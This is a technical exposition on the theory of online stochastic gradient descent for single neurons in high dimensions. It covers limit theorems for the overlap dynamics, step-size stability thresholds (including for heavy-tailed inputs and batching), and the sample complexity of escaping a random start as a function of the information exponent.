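For standard Gaussian inputs the inequality holds with K² = 2, by a classical tail bound for sums of squared Gaussians. With d = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000 steps, log(2T/δ) is 19.1 and the right-hand side is 913. So with 99 per cent probability, all million inputs have squared lengths within 9.2 per cent of 10,000. For a trillion steps the margin grows to just 12.2 per cent, because the bound depends on T only through its logarithm.

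Barzilai and Shamir also give a simpler version, in which every |x|² lies between d/2 and 3d/2 with high probability if d is at least a constant times log(2T/δ). With K² = 2 the constant is 64, and at d = 10,000 this covers more than 10⁶⁵ steps. So the lengths of the inputs stay bounded without a hard cap for any number of steps polynomial in d, and for much longer runs too.

The projections z and z* need separate treatment because they do not concentrate. Their largest values over T steps are about √(2 log T) times their standard deviations, or roughly 5 standard deviations for a million steps. For a linear neuron, the largest |a| is therefore only a few times its typical value. With an activation that has steep tails, the same projection produces a much larger step.

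### The proof by Goldt and colleagues

The convergence theorem that Goldt and colleagues proved covers networks with any fixed number of neurons. It has four assumptions:

- the inputs and the label noise are independent Gaussian draws, fresh at every step;
- the activation is bounded, and so are its first two derivatives;
- the starting values of the overlaps are deterministic and bounded by a constant;
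- the number of neurons, the noise level and the step sizes are finite constants.

Under these assumptions, for any fixed time T, the average distance between the overlaps after n steps and the solution of the equations at time n/d is at most

C(T)/√d for every n up to T·d.

The constant C(T) depends on T but not on d. The rate 1/√d matches the size of the random sums above. The theorem does not cover linear or ReLU neurons, whose activations are unbounded, although the same paper studies both.

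Goldt and colleagues first show that the average change in one step differs from the right-hand side of the equations divided by d by at most order d^(−3/2). Over T·d steps, these differences add up to at most order 1/√d. They then show by induction over the steps that the random part of one step has a mean square of order 1/d². The variance of the overlaps is zero at the start because the starting state is deterministic. Assuming the variance is of order n/d² after n steps, they use a Taylor expansion and the bounded derivatives of the activation to show that one more step adds only order 1/d². The variance after T·d steps is therefore at most of order T/d.

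The bounds in this argument hold only if the weights stay bounded, which takes another induction. Goldt and colleagues write it out for the weights of the output layer. If such a weight is below a constant before a step, the bounded activation limits its change in that step to order 1/d, so it is still below a constant afterwards. The constant has to grow slightly at each step, and the growth is easiest to see for a single neuron with |a| ≤ G. Since 2√q ≤ 1 + q, the bound on dq/dt above gives

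1 + q(t) ≤ (1 + q(0)) e^(Ct), with C = ηG + η²G².

In discrete steps, each example multiplies the bound by about 1 + C/d, so after T·d examples the bound has grown by a factor of about e^(CT). The theorem needs a fixed time horizon because of this exponential growth. The bound is also very loose. For the erf neuron with η = 1, G is just under 1 and C is about 2, so the bound allows q to reach about 20,000 by t = 5, whereas q is 0.59 at that time in the previous section's trajectory.

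Goldt and colleagues finish with a coupling argument from work by Wang and co-workers on generative adversarial networks. They introduce an intermediate process that takes its average steps from the differential equations, evaluated at the true state, and its random parts from the real run. This process differs from the real run by the accumulated error in the averages, and from a purely deterministic recursion by the accumulated random part, amplified by feedback. The deterministic recursion is Euler's method for the differential equations with step 1/d, which has an error of order 1/d. The supplement also gives order 1/d for the accumulated random part, but that is the order of its mean square. The distance itself is of order 1/√d, and the final rate is the same either way.

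### A general limit theorem

Global bounds on the activation exclude many cases where the equations work well. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, replaced these bounds with conditions that need to hold only while the tracked quantities stay in a bounded region. Their theorem applies to online SGD on any loss, with any finite list of summary statistics such as m and q, and with fixed or random starting values.

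They split the loss on one example into its average Φ and a random remainder H, and write V for the covariance matrix of the gradient of H. Let δ be the factor that multiplies the gradient, which is η/d here. A second-order Taylor expansion of a statistic u over one step gives three terms:

- the population drift, −∇Φ·∇u, which is the change under gradient flow on the average loss;
- the corrector, (δ/2) times the sum over i and j of Vᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼu, which comes from the squared random part of the step;
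- the volatility, δ ∇u·V∇u, which measures the random fluctuations that survive in the limit.

If these terms approach functions of the summary statistics alone as the dimension grows, the whole path of the statistics converges in distribution to the solution of a stochastic differential equation whose coefficients are those functions. If the volatility is zero, the equation is an ordinary differential equation.

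For a single neuron, the overlap m is linear in w, so its second derivatives are zero and it has no corrector. The squared norm q has second derivative 2 in every direction, so its corrector is δ times the trace of V. The trace is close to d·E[a²], so the corrector is close to ηE[a²]. Time in the theorem advances by δ per step, or η per d examples, so the corrector adds about η²E[a²] per unit of t, which is the noise heating. The volatility of m is (η/d) times the variance of a z*, which vanishes as d grows.

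If the step size δ shrinks faster than 1/d, the corrector vanishes and the statistics follow gradient flow. If δ is proportional to 1/d, which Ben Arous and colleagues call the critical scaling, the corrector remains and can change where training ends up.

They demonstrate this by estimating a hidden unit vector from noisy matrices. Each example is β times the outer product of the hidden vector with itself, plus a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise, and SGD fits the outer product of w with itself. In the notation used here, gradient flow ends with r² = 0 and m² = β. With a critical step size, the corrector holds r² at η/2. If β exceeds η/2, m² settles at β − η/2. For smaller β, the only stable end point has m = 0. At β = 1.2 and η = 2, the final alignment is √(0.2/1.2) ≈ 0.41, whereas gradient flow reaches 1. At β = 0.8 and η = 2, the final alignment is 0. Their simulations show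 both cases in dimension 1,500 over 15,000 steps.

The theorem's conditions limit moments rather than maximum values. On any region where the statistics are bounded, the average of |∇H|⁸ must be at most a constant times δ⁻⁴. For a neuron with Gaussian inputs, this means that a must have a finite eighth moment, as it does for every polynomial activation when q is bounded. The constants may grow as the region expands.

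The proof follows training until the statistics first leave a bounded region, called a compact set, and shows convergence up to that time. It then repeats the argument for larger and larger regions. If the solution of the limiting equation stays inside some region until time T, the probability that the real run leaves a slightly larger region before T goes to zero as d grows. To prove that the weights stay bounded until T, it is therefore enough to analyze the limiting equation.

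Even when training follows a deterministic curve, the result can depend on the random starting weights. In another of their examples, a two-layer network learns a Gaussian version of the XOR problem, a classification task that a single layer cannot solve. With four hidden neurons, the limiting equations involve 22 statistics, and training from random Gaussian weights has a 29/32 probability of converging to a classifier whose error does not vanish.

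### Inputs with unequal variances

When the coordinates of x have different variances, two numbers no longer suffice. Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023), in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, derived equations for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded as d grows. Let λᵢ be the variance of the input along the i-th principal direction, and let wᵢ and w*ᵢ be the components of w and w* along it. For one neuron, their system is equivalent to

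d(wᵢw*ᵢ)/dt = −ηλᵢ (A wᵢw*ᵢ + B w*ᵢ²)

d(wᵢ²)/dt = −2ηλᵢ (A wᵢ² + B wᵢw*ᵢ) + η²λᵢ E[a²]/d,

where A and B are the average derivatives of a with respect to z and z*. There are now 2d equations, but they interact only through A, B and E[a²]. Those three averages depend on the weights through just two sums, Σλᵢwᵢw*ᵢ and Σλᵢwᵢ². If every λᵢ is 1, adding up the equations gives back the closed pair for m and q.

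For any fixed time, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues prove that SGD stays within d^(−ε) of the solution, for some positive ε, as long as the weights have not exceeded a preset length. The probability of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/d, which is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on the average distance. They remove the length condition when the loss, as a function of z and z*, grows no faster than a quadratic, as it does for a linear or ReLU neuron under the squared loss. The squared length then grows at most exponentially in t, by much the same argument as for a bounded a, so the weights cannot become infinite in finite time.

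The same paper introduces an approximation called homogenized SGD, which keeps all d weights. The weights move continuously down the gradient of the average loss, with added Gaussian noise of variance η²λᵢE[a²]/d per unit of time in direction i. The noise in any one direction disappears as d grows, but the d directions together produce the full noise-driven increase in q. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) contains a similar result for networks in which each effective weight is a product of trainable parameters: the random term remains in the path of the full weight vector but becomes negligible for the summary statistics.

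### Long times and rare large steps

All of these theorems concern a number of examples proportional to d, or slightly more. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues can extend this to c·d·log d examples, for a small constant c, when the functions in the equations do not change too steeply. The extension stops there because the feedback factor e^(Lt) equals d^(cL) at t = c log d, and the random part, of order 1/√d, stays small when multiplied by this factor only if cL is below 1/2.

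This is too short for many of the interesting targets. For information exponent 2 or more, m = 0 is a fixed point of the equation for m. A random start has m of order 1/√d, which is within the error of the theorems, so the theorems don't rule out that it stays near 0 and never learns. For exponent 3, spherical SGD needs about d² examples, which at d = 10,000 means t ≈ 10,000, and a guarantee that worsens exponentially in t gives no useful bound at such times.

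The theorem by Ben Arous and colleagues does describe the neighbourhood of a fixed point if the statistic m is magnified to √d·m. The volatility of √d·m does not vanish, so its limit is a stochastic equation. In the matrix example with η = 2, the drift of √d·m points towards zero when β is below 1 and away from zero when β is above 1. But this limit also covers only a fixed rescaled time. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* includes a proof that these magnified fluctuations, unlike the smooth curves, generally depend on more than the mean and variance of the input coordinates.

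Rare large steps are a separate gap in the theorems, which remove them only by letting d grow. Consider a student with activation z³ − 3z, weights of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal to w*, and a teacher with the same activation, at η = 0.01 and d = 10,000. The root-mean-square length of a step is 0.006. An input with z = 5 gives σ(z) = 110 and σ′(z) = 72, so a is about 7,900 and the step has length 0.79. This one example raises q from 1 to about 1.55. Projections of this size or larger occur about once in 1.7 million inputs, so a run of 10,000 examples probably won't include one, and a run of ten million probably will. At a fixed t the largest such step shrinks roughly as (log d)^(5/2)/√d, so these steps do not appear in the limiting equations. Concentration of |x|² does not prevent them, since the input in this example can have an ordinary length. If the inputs also vary in overall scale,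 even a linear neuron can take steps of this kind.

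## What step size keeps a linear or monotone neuron bounded?

In the limit of large d, the equation for D predicts a finite error for a linear neuron on Gaussian inputs at every step size between 0 and 2. This limit leaves out how the threshold depends on the dimension, unequal input variances and the tails of the inputs. Valeyre solved the linear neuron exactly for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, in any dimension.

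### The exact solution for a linear neuron

Let λᵢ be the variance of the input along its i-th principal direction, and let uᵢ be the average of (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)² over many runs. Write μ = η/d for the factor in front of the gradient, and s for the standard deviation of the label noise, as before. Squaring the update and averaging over a fresh example gives

uᵢ ← (1 − 2μλᵢ + 2μ²λᵢ²) uᵢ + μ²λᵢ (F + s²), with F = Σ λⱼuⱼ.

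F is the average squared error on clean labels. Products of errors in two different directions drop out, because the average of xᵢ²xⱼxₖ is zero whenever j and k differ. The d equations are therefore closed without approximation and are coupled only through F.

Suppose the errors have settled, so that each uᵢ equals its updated value. Solving for uᵢ, multiplying by λᵢ and adding up gives

F = Γ (F + s²), with Γ = (μ/2) Σ λᵢ/(1 − μλᵢ).

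The prediction errors disturb all the weights, and those disturbances sustain a further squared error Γ times as large, which disturbs the weights again. The sum of these further errors is finite only if Γ is below 1, and it then equals F = s²Γ/(1 − Γ). Valeyre proves that the errors converge from every starting point when μ is below the value at which Γ = 1, and that they grow exponentially when μ is above it. At that value, label noise makes them grow in proportion to the number of examples.

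If every variance is 1, then Γ = dμ/(2 − 2μ), and the critical step size is

η = 2d/(d + 2).

The critical value is 0.67 for d = 1, 1.67 for d = 10 and 1.9996 for d = 10,000. The error shrinks fastest at half this value, which for large d is about the η = 1 in the earlier table.

The weight vector averaged over runs can converge even when single runs are unstable. Its error along direction i is multiplied by 1 − μλᵢ per example, so with unit variances it converges for every η below 2d, or 20,000 at d = 10,000. For η between 2 and 20,000, single runs end up very far from w*, but in different directions, so their errors cancel in the average.

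Signal-processing engineers know the linear neuron as the least-mean-squares (LMS) adaptive filter, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, and they had the exact step-size condition long before Valeyre. *A Note on the Convergence Analysis of LMS Adaptive Filters* (Foley and Boland, 1988) credits the condition to Horowitz and Senne, with later support from Feuer and Weinstein, and shortens the proof with a theorem of Gantmacher. Valeyre arrives at the same condition and adds a short derivation in teacher-student terms and explicit formulas for the effect of the input spectrum and the batch size.

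### Unequal variances and the effective rank

The critical step size depends on the variances mainly through their sum. Scale the inputs so that the largest variance is 1, and call the sum of all the variances the effective rank Ω. It equals d when all variances are equal and can be far smaller when a few directions dominate. Valeyre shows that

2d/(Ω + 2) ≤ critical η < 2d/Ω.

The upper bound on the raw step μ is 2 divided by the average squared length of the inputs, a rule of thumb that filter engineers already used. Gradient descent on the average loss only needs μ to be below 2 divided by the largest variance, so the noise from using single examples lowers the threshold by a factor of about Ω.

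Valeyre's simulation has ten inputs with standard deviations 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, so Ω = 3.85. The critical η is 3.81, more than twice the 1.67 for ten inputs of variance 1. The label noise has variance 1, and the average squared error of each weight starts at 1, for a total of 10. The exact formula gives these final totals:

| Step size η | Final total squared weight error |
|---|---|
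| 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.96 |
| 3.6 | 28 |
| 4 | none (diverges) |

At η = 3.6 the student is stable but ends further from the teacher than it began. The simulated curves, averaged over 40,000 runs, diverge at η = 4. The curves for η = 1 and η = 2 cross because the student learns faster at first with the larger step but settles at a higher error.

When the variances fall off quickly, adding inputs barely lowers the critical raw step μ. If the i-th variance is 1/i², μ is about 0.61 for every d from 100 upwards. With d = 1,000, it is 0.25 for variances 1/i and 0.002 for equal variances. But a weight learns slowly when its input has low variance, and the sum of the variances limits how much a larger step can speed it up. For the 1/i² spectrum with d = 1,000, the time constant of the slowest error is above 400,000 examples by Valeyre's bound. With equal variances and the best step size, it is about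 1,000.

For least squares, the same rule holds when the data are reused. In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) analysed repeated passes over a fixed dataset whose size grows in proportion to d. In the scaling used here, their convergence condition is again a raw step below 2 divided by the average squared length of the inputs.

### Averaging over a batch

If each step averages the gradients of B fresh examples, the random part of the step has a variance B times smaller. Valeyre's critical step size for inputs of unit variance becomes

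η = 2dB/(d + B + 1).

At d = 10,000 this is 198 for B = 100, about 10,000 for B = 10,000, and 19,800 for B = 1,000,000, close to the limit of 20,000 for gradient descent on the average loss. For small batches, this matches the rule engineers use for large networks of raising the step size in proportion to the batch size. The rule fails once B approaches d, or the effective rank when the variances differ. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed but not the number of examples, because the best error reduction per example, 1/(d + B + 1), falls as B grows.

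*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff, 2023) finds the exact stability threshold for the step size near a minimum of a general loss and proves that it never decreases as the batch grows. It also shows that mini-batch training is as stable as a mixture that takes a full-batch step with some probability and a single-example step otherwise, and concludes that moderate batches already come very close to full-batch stability. For isotropic inputs, what counts as moderate depends on d. With d = 10,000, a batch of 100 still allows only one hundredth of the full-batch step.

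### What heavy tails do to the threshold

For independent coordinates with fourth moment κ, the correction from the previous section makes the critical step size 2d/(d + κ − 1). Binary inputs of ±1 have κ = 1, so their critical step size is exactly 2 in every dimension. Lim and Mathew, in *Convergence Analysis of Constrained Joint Adaptation in Recording Channels*, likewise found that an LMS filter with linear constraints on its weights tolerates a wider range of step sizes for binary data.

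In high dimensions, the tails of the individual coordinates hardly affect the threshold. For Laplace-distributed coordinates, which have κ = 6, it is still 1.999 at d = 10,000. The threshold changes more when all the coordinates of an example are large together, as with recordings made at different volumes.

Let x = c g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and c is an independent random scale with E[c²] = 1. The average squared length of x is still d. For v = w − w*, a noiseless example changes the squared distance on average by

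−2μ|v|² + μ²E[(v·x)²|x|²] = (−2μ + μ²(d + 2)E[c⁴]) |v|².

The distance shrinks on average only if η < 2d/((d + 2)E[c⁴]), which for large d is

η < 2/E[c⁴].

E[c⁴] is at least 1, so a random scale can only lower the threshold. The table gives the large-d values for several distributions. Under the last three, x is multivariate Student-t, with heavier tails for fewer degrees of freedom.

| Distribution of the scale c | E[c⁴] | Largest stable η |
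|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 |
| c² is 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 1 per cent of examples are ten times as long as the rest | 25.5 | 0.078 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom | 2 | 1 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 3 | 0.67 |
| Student-t, 4 or fewer | infinite | none |

An example with scale c acts on the weights like an ordinary example with step size ηc². If ηc² exceeds 2, the step overshoots so far that the student ends up further from the teacher. The average of c⁴ measures how much error this overshooting adds, and when it is infinite, no positive step size is small enough to keep the neuron bounded.

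Dividing each step by the squared length of the input removes the problem. The update w ← w − η e x/|x|² treats long and short examples alike, and for noiseless labels it never increases the distance from w to the target weights as long as η is between 0 and 2. *Supervised Learning of Perceptron and Output Feedback Dynamic Networks* (Rupp and Sayed, 1997) cites earlier results that η = 1 converges fastest for Gaussian inputs and for inputs of the form c g.

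### A guarantee for every example

The thresholds so far control only averages. If the inputs are bounded and the labels are noiseless, we can control every step with a short argument that also covers nonlinear neurons.

Assume that |x|² ≤ B² for every input, that the activation satisfies 0 ≤ σ′ ≤ L, and that the labels are y = σ(w*·x) without noise. Let z and z* be the projections of x on w and w*, and let e = σ(z) − σ(z*). Since v·x = z − z*, one step changes the squared distance to the teacher by

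−2μ σ′(z) e (z − z*) + μ² σ′(z)² e² |x|².

Because σ never decreases, e and z − z* have the same sign. Because its slope is at most L, |e| is at most L|z − z*|. Together these give e(z − z*) ≥ e²/L. In the other term, σ′(z)² is at most Lσ′(z). The change is therefore at most

−μ σ′(z) e² (2/L − μLB²),

which is never positive if μ ≤ 2/(L²B²).

So the distance to w* cannot rise, whatever the order of the examples, and |w| never exceeds |w*| plus the starting distance. For ±1 inputs, B² = d and the condition becomes η ≤ 2/L². This limit is 2 for a linear or ReLU neuron, and π for the erf neuron, whose steepest slope is √(2/π). Gaussian inputs have no strict bound on their length. But by the limit in the previous section, a million of them at d = 10,000 all have squared length at most 10,913 with 99 per cent probability, so with that probability the guarantee holds over a million examples for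 a ReLU neuron with η up to 1.83.

The argument uses monotonicity twice, to show that e and z − z* have matching signs and that σ′(z) ≥ 0. It fails for an activation such as z², which falls and then rises, because an example with z = −0.5 and z* = 1 pushes the student away from w* and towards −w*. Even when the guarantee holds, the student may not reach the teacher. For example, a ReLU student doesn't move on examples where its projection is negative.

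Label noise breaks the guarantee, because a student placed exactly at w* can only move away. If the noise ζ has mean 0 and variance s², the terms linear in ζ average out, and the expected squared distance increases by at most μ²L²B²s² per example. With B² = d, this bound allows growth of up to η²L²s² per unit of rescaled time. The linear neuron still settles at a finite error because its restoring force grows with the distance, but the per-example argument alone does not show this for other activations.

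Two other treatments replace it with weaker statements. Rupp and Sayed make no statistical assumptions about the noise and bound the total squared estimation error by a multiple of the initial squared distance plus the total squared noise. Their update leaves out the factor σ′(z), so the corresponding limit on the raw step is 2/(L|x|²). They simulated a sigmoid neuron with nine weights and ±1 inputs, averaged over 50 runs. The limit predicted the onset of instability well for a gentle sigmoid, which is nearly linear over the range of the inputs. For steeper sigmoids, the limit was lower than necessary, and steps above it converged faster.

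*Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020) drops the assumption that a neuron produced the labels. It studies full-batch gradient descent from zero weights, with bounded inputs and an activation whose slope lies between γ > 0 and L. The squared distance from the weights to any fixed vector of length 1 falls at every iteration until the student's error is within a factor of about 6L³/γ² of that vector's loss. The distance argument therefore still works with imperfect labels, but only until the error reaches a level that depends on those labels.

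### Stability near the teacher

The per-example condition must allow for the worst input, so larger steps may still work on average. Very close to the teacher, e is approximately σ′(z*)(v·x), and the neuron behaves like a linear neuron that receives the input σ′(z*)x. This is an input with a random scale, and the scale depends on x only through its component along w*. In the other d − 1 directions it acts like the independent scale c above, without the normalisation E[c²] = 1. For large d, the perpendicular part of the weights then follows

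dr²/dt = −(2ηE[σ′²] − η²E[σ′⁴]) r²,

apart from a term that comes from the error along w* and dies out with it. The averages run over the teacher's projection z*. The student is stable near w* if

η < 2E[σ′(z*)²]/E[σ′(z*)⁴].

Since σ′⁴ ≤ L²σ′², this threshold is at least 2/L², with equality only when the slope is always 0 or L.

| Activation | Per-example limit on η for ±1 inputs | Local threshold on η for Gaussian inputs |
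|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU with slope 0.5 for negative inputs | 2 | 2.35 |
| erf(z/√2) | π ≈ 3.14 | π√15/3 ≈ 4.06 |

The last entry is the critical step size that Biehl and Schwarze found for the erf neuron. At η = 4, an example with z* near 0 has an effective step ησ′(z*)² of about 2.5 and overshoots, while an example with z* = 1 has an effective step of 0.94 and brings the student closer. Averaged over examples, the updates are just barely stable. The slopes are different when the student is far from w*, so the local threshold does not guarantee stability there.

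### When the average diverges and the typical run does not

All the thresholds for averages concern the mean of the squared distance, and a few extreme runs can dominate a mean. The effect is largest at d = 1, where a noiseless linear neuron follows

w − w* ← (1 − ηx²)(w − w*).

Each example multiplies the average squared distance to w* by E[(1 − ηx²)²] = 1 − 2η + 3η², which is below 1 only for η < 2/3. In a single run, log|w − w*| is a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it falls at a steady average rate if E log|1 − ηx²| is negative. For Gaussian x, this holds up to η ≈ 2.42.

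| Step size η | Factor per example for the average squared distance | Factor per example in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.33 |

At η = 1, the average of |w − w*|² after 100 examples is 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ times its starting value, but in a typical run |w − w*| shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁸. The average comes from runs with so many large inputs that they would never be seen in an experiment.

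Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the sign of this average logarithm determines whether a one-dimensional run converges in probability, for any distribution of the data. Convergence of the average distance implies convergence in probability, but the reverse need not hold. The distinction matters at saddle points where the gradient noise vanishes. There, the average distance to the saddle diverges from almost every starting point, yet typical runs can still converge to it. The average and typical behavior also differ in adaptive filters. *On the learning mechanism of adaptive filters* reports that learning curves of one-weight LMS filters, averaged over many runs, have two rates of convergence, with the faster one later, and can converge where the mean-square analysis predicts divergence.

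With label noise, the weight in a typical run settles into a stationary distribution with infinite variance when 2/3 < η < 2.42. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) established the same behavior for linear regression in any dimension. The probability of a deviation larger than u falls as u^(−α), where for one weight α solves E|1 − ηx²|^α = 1. At η = 1, the left-hand side is 0.97 for α = 1 and 2 for α = 2, so α lies between 1 and 2, which makes the mean finite and the variance infinite.

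The weight distribution still has heavy tails at step sizes below 2/3. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) proves that the stationary distribution is heavy-tailed at every step size when the inputs can take any value in space. At η = 0.5, for instance, the variance is finite, but the fourth moment is infinite because E[(1 − ηx²)⁴] is 2.56, which is greater than 1.

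For Gaussian inputs, the step-size thresholds for average and typical runs both approach 2 as d grows. A noiseless example moves a linear student away from the teacher only if |x|² exceeds 2d/η. At η = 1, this happens for 16 per cent of examples when d = 1, but when d = 10,000 it requires a squared length 71 standard deviations above the mean. In high dimensions, each example changes the squared distance by a fraction of order 1/d, so the average logarithm of the factor by which it changes is nearly the logarithm of the average factor.

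When inputs have a random scale, the typical run can diverge along with the average. This happens at any fixed η for Student-t inputs with between two and four degrees of freedom, because when d is large, inputs long enough to increase the distance several-fold occur more often than once every d examples.

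## How does a neuron that starts at random find the hidden direction?

A step size that keeps the weights bounded can still be far too large for the neuron to find w*. Linear and increasing activations have information exponent 1, so the neuron's overlap with w* starts to grow at once. For larger exponents, the average loss is almost flat at a random start, and the noise in the steps can outweigh the slight slope. Spherical SGD separates this problem from the growth of the weights by resetting them to unit length after each step, so the overlap m equals the alignment ρ.

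### The growth law

Suppose the student has the same activation as the teacher, σ = Σ uⱼhⱼ, and the labels contain no noise. The student's projection z is then m z* plus an independent Gaussian of variance 1 − m². Averaging hⱼ(z) over the independent part gives mʲhⱼ(z*). Since different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, the average squared loss is

L(m) = Σ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ).

Its gradient with respect to w is L′(m)w*. The length reset cancels the part of a step that points along w, which leaves a fraction 1 − m² of the movement along w*. For small step sizes the overlap therefore obeys

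dm/dt = η(1 − m²) Σ j uⱼ² m^(j−1).

Near a random start m is tiny and the lowest power dominates, so

dm/dt ≈ ηc m^(k−1), with c = k uₖ².

From a starting overlap m₀ > 0, the solutions are

- k = 1: m = m₀ + ηct
- k = 2: m = m₀ exp(ηct)
- k ≥ 3: m = m₀ / (1 − (k − 2)ηc m₀^(k−2) t)^(1/(k−2))

Starting from m₀ = 1/√d, the overlap reaches a constant size after a time of order 1/η for k = 1, log d/η for k = 2 and d^((k−2)/2)/η for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 3, it grows slowly for most of that time and then rises quickly. For example, when k = 3 and d = 10,000, the overlap takes half of the total time to double from 0.01 to 0.02, and 90 per cent of it to reach 0.1.

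The next table comes from the full equation, including the factor 1 − m², for an activation that is a single Hermite polynomial hₖ. Times are in units of 1/η, and we treat m = 0.5 as the border between search and descent.

| Exponent k | Search: m from 0.01 to 0.5 | Descent: m from 0.5 to 0.99 | Share of time in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.10 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 62% |
| 3 | 32.8 | 1.03 | 97% |
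| 4 | 1,251 | 1.00 | 99.9% |

The descent takes about the same time for every exponent. When k is 2 or more, the search takes longer as the dimension grows. For k = 3, it would take ten times as long at d = 1,000,000.

### Drift against noise

Based on this evidence alone, a larger η would shorten every entry in the table. But noise limits how large η can be, and it affects the overlap in two ways.

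Each step adds a nearly perpendicular random vector of squared length about η²V/d, where V is the average of a² and a is again the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Resetting the length then shrinks the whole weight vector, including its overlap with w*. This adds a term −½η²Vm to the growth law. For k = 2, the drift (the average movement of m) is also proportional to m, so m grows only if η is below 2c/V. For k ≥ 3, the drift at the start is much smaller than m, and growth from m₀ = 1/√d requires

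η < (2c/V) d^(−(k−2)/2).

The overlap itself also wanders. After time t the random parts of the steps have moved it by about η√(V₁t/d), where V₁ is the variance of a z*. If this exceeds 1/√d, the noise can carry the neuron back to the equator, the set of weight vectors with m = 0. A run of length t therefore tolerates a step size of at most about 1/√(V₁t). But the drift needs the product ηt to be at least d^((k−2)/2)/((k − 2)c) when k ≥ 3. Both conditions hold only if

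t ≥ V₁d^(k−2) / ((k − 2)²c²).

Since t is the number of examples divided by d, the neuron needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

For k = 1, a small constant step size satisfies both conditions within a constant time, so the number of examples is of order d. For k = 2, the same reasoning gives η of order 1/log d and d(log d)² examples, which is a slight overestimate. Noise that enters late matters less because the overlap has already grown. When the noise is weighted by when it enters, its total variance relative to m₀² is of order η instead of η log d, so a small constant η is enough and the number of examples falls to d log d.

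| Exponent k | Step size, up to constants | Examples, up to constants | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 1 | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | d^(−1/2) | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | d^(−1) | d³ | 10¹² |

For the activation h₃, the drift constant c is 3, and V₁ near the start is 114 for the squared loss and 21 for the correlation loss. The formula for t then gives about 12.7d² examples with the squared loss and 2.3d² with the correlation loss, or 1.3 billion and 230 million at d = 10,000. Both losses have the same average on the sphere, so they have the same drift. The squared loss is noisier because its gradient also contains the student's own output, which is unrelated to w* near the start.

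### The theorems of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath

Ben Arous and colleagues proved these counts, up to logarithms, for spherical SGD on any problem in which the average loss is a function φ(m) of the overlap alone. They assume that

- φ′(m) is negative for every m between 0 and 1, so that gradient flow on the average loss reaches w* from any start with positive overlap;
- the random part of the gradient on one example has bounded variance along w*, and for some ι > 0 the average of its length to the power 4 + ι is at most a constant times d^((4+ι)/2);
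- the first k − 1 derivatives of φ are zero at m = 0, the k-th is negative there and the next is bounded;
- the starting point is uniformly random on the half of the sphere where m ≥ 0.

When the inputs are Gaussian and the student has the same activation as the teacher, the conditions on the loss hold if the derivative of the activation grows at most polynomially. They still hold if the labels contain independent noise with a finite moment of some order above four.

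Let T be the number of examples divided by d, and let A ≪ B mean that A/B goes to zero as d grows. T may grow at most polynomially in d. The positive result requires a step size η satisfying 1/T ≪ η ≪ 1/√T.

| Exponent k | Final alignment tends to 1 if | Alignment stays near 0 throughout if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T ≫ 1 | T ≪ 1 |
| 2 | T ≫ (log d)² | T ≪ log d |
| 3 or more | T ≫ d^(k−2)(log d)² | T ≪ d^(k−2) |

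The negative results hold for any bounded step size when k is 1 or 2, and for step sizes of at most order 1/√T when k ≥ 3. When k = 1, a suitable step size gives weak recovery with probability close to 1 if T is a large enough constant, but no bounded step size does if the constant is too small. Perfect alignment needs T to grow without limit even in the simple problem of estimating the mean of a Gaussian vector.

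The lower edge of the step-size window is too low for k ≥ 2. By the growth law, ηT must be much larger than d^((k−2)/2), or than log d when k = 2. Otherwise the examples run out before the drift has moved the overlap much. The proof uses this stronger condition. For k ≥ 3, the corrected window runs from d^((k−2)/2)/T to 1/√T and closes at T = d^(k−2). At d = 10,000 and k = 3, a run of 10¹⁰ examples allows step sizes between roughly 0.0001 and 0.001, while at 10⁸ examples both edges are 0.01.

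For k ≥ 3 and step sizes that do not shrink with d, their argument rules out success only for runs shorter than about d^(k/2) examples, which is why they quote d^(3/2), with a logarithm, for the activation z³ − 3z, where k = 3. Such large steps do not seem to help, because the shrinkage from the length reset outweighs the drift near the equator. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* gives a lower bound of about d^(k−1) steps, up to logarithms, for SGD on the correlation loss without any reset when k ≥ 2.

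The proof can't show that m follows the average curve during the search, because the random part of m is as large as m₀ itself. Ben Arous and colleagues instead prove a one-sided bound. With high probability, until m reaches a small constant, the overlap after n examples satisfies

mₙ ≥ m₀/2 + (C η/d) Σ mᵢ^(k−1),

where the sum runs over the earlier steps and C is a positive constant. To get it, they bound the largest excursion of the accumulated noise over the whole run with Doob's maximal inequality, which controls the maximum of a martingale by its variance at the end. They show separately that the length reset costs at most half of the drift. The inequality describes the growth law with half the starting overlap and a slower clock, so its solutions grow like the ones above with different constants. The lower bounds use the reverse inequality, restarted each time the overlap returns from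 negative to positive values.

### Search and descent

Once the overlap m exceeds a fixed positive constant, the noise no longer matters in the limit and m follows gradient flow on the average loss. For k ≥ 2, Ben Arous and colleagues conclude that the neuron uses nearly all the data in the search, before m reaches that constant.

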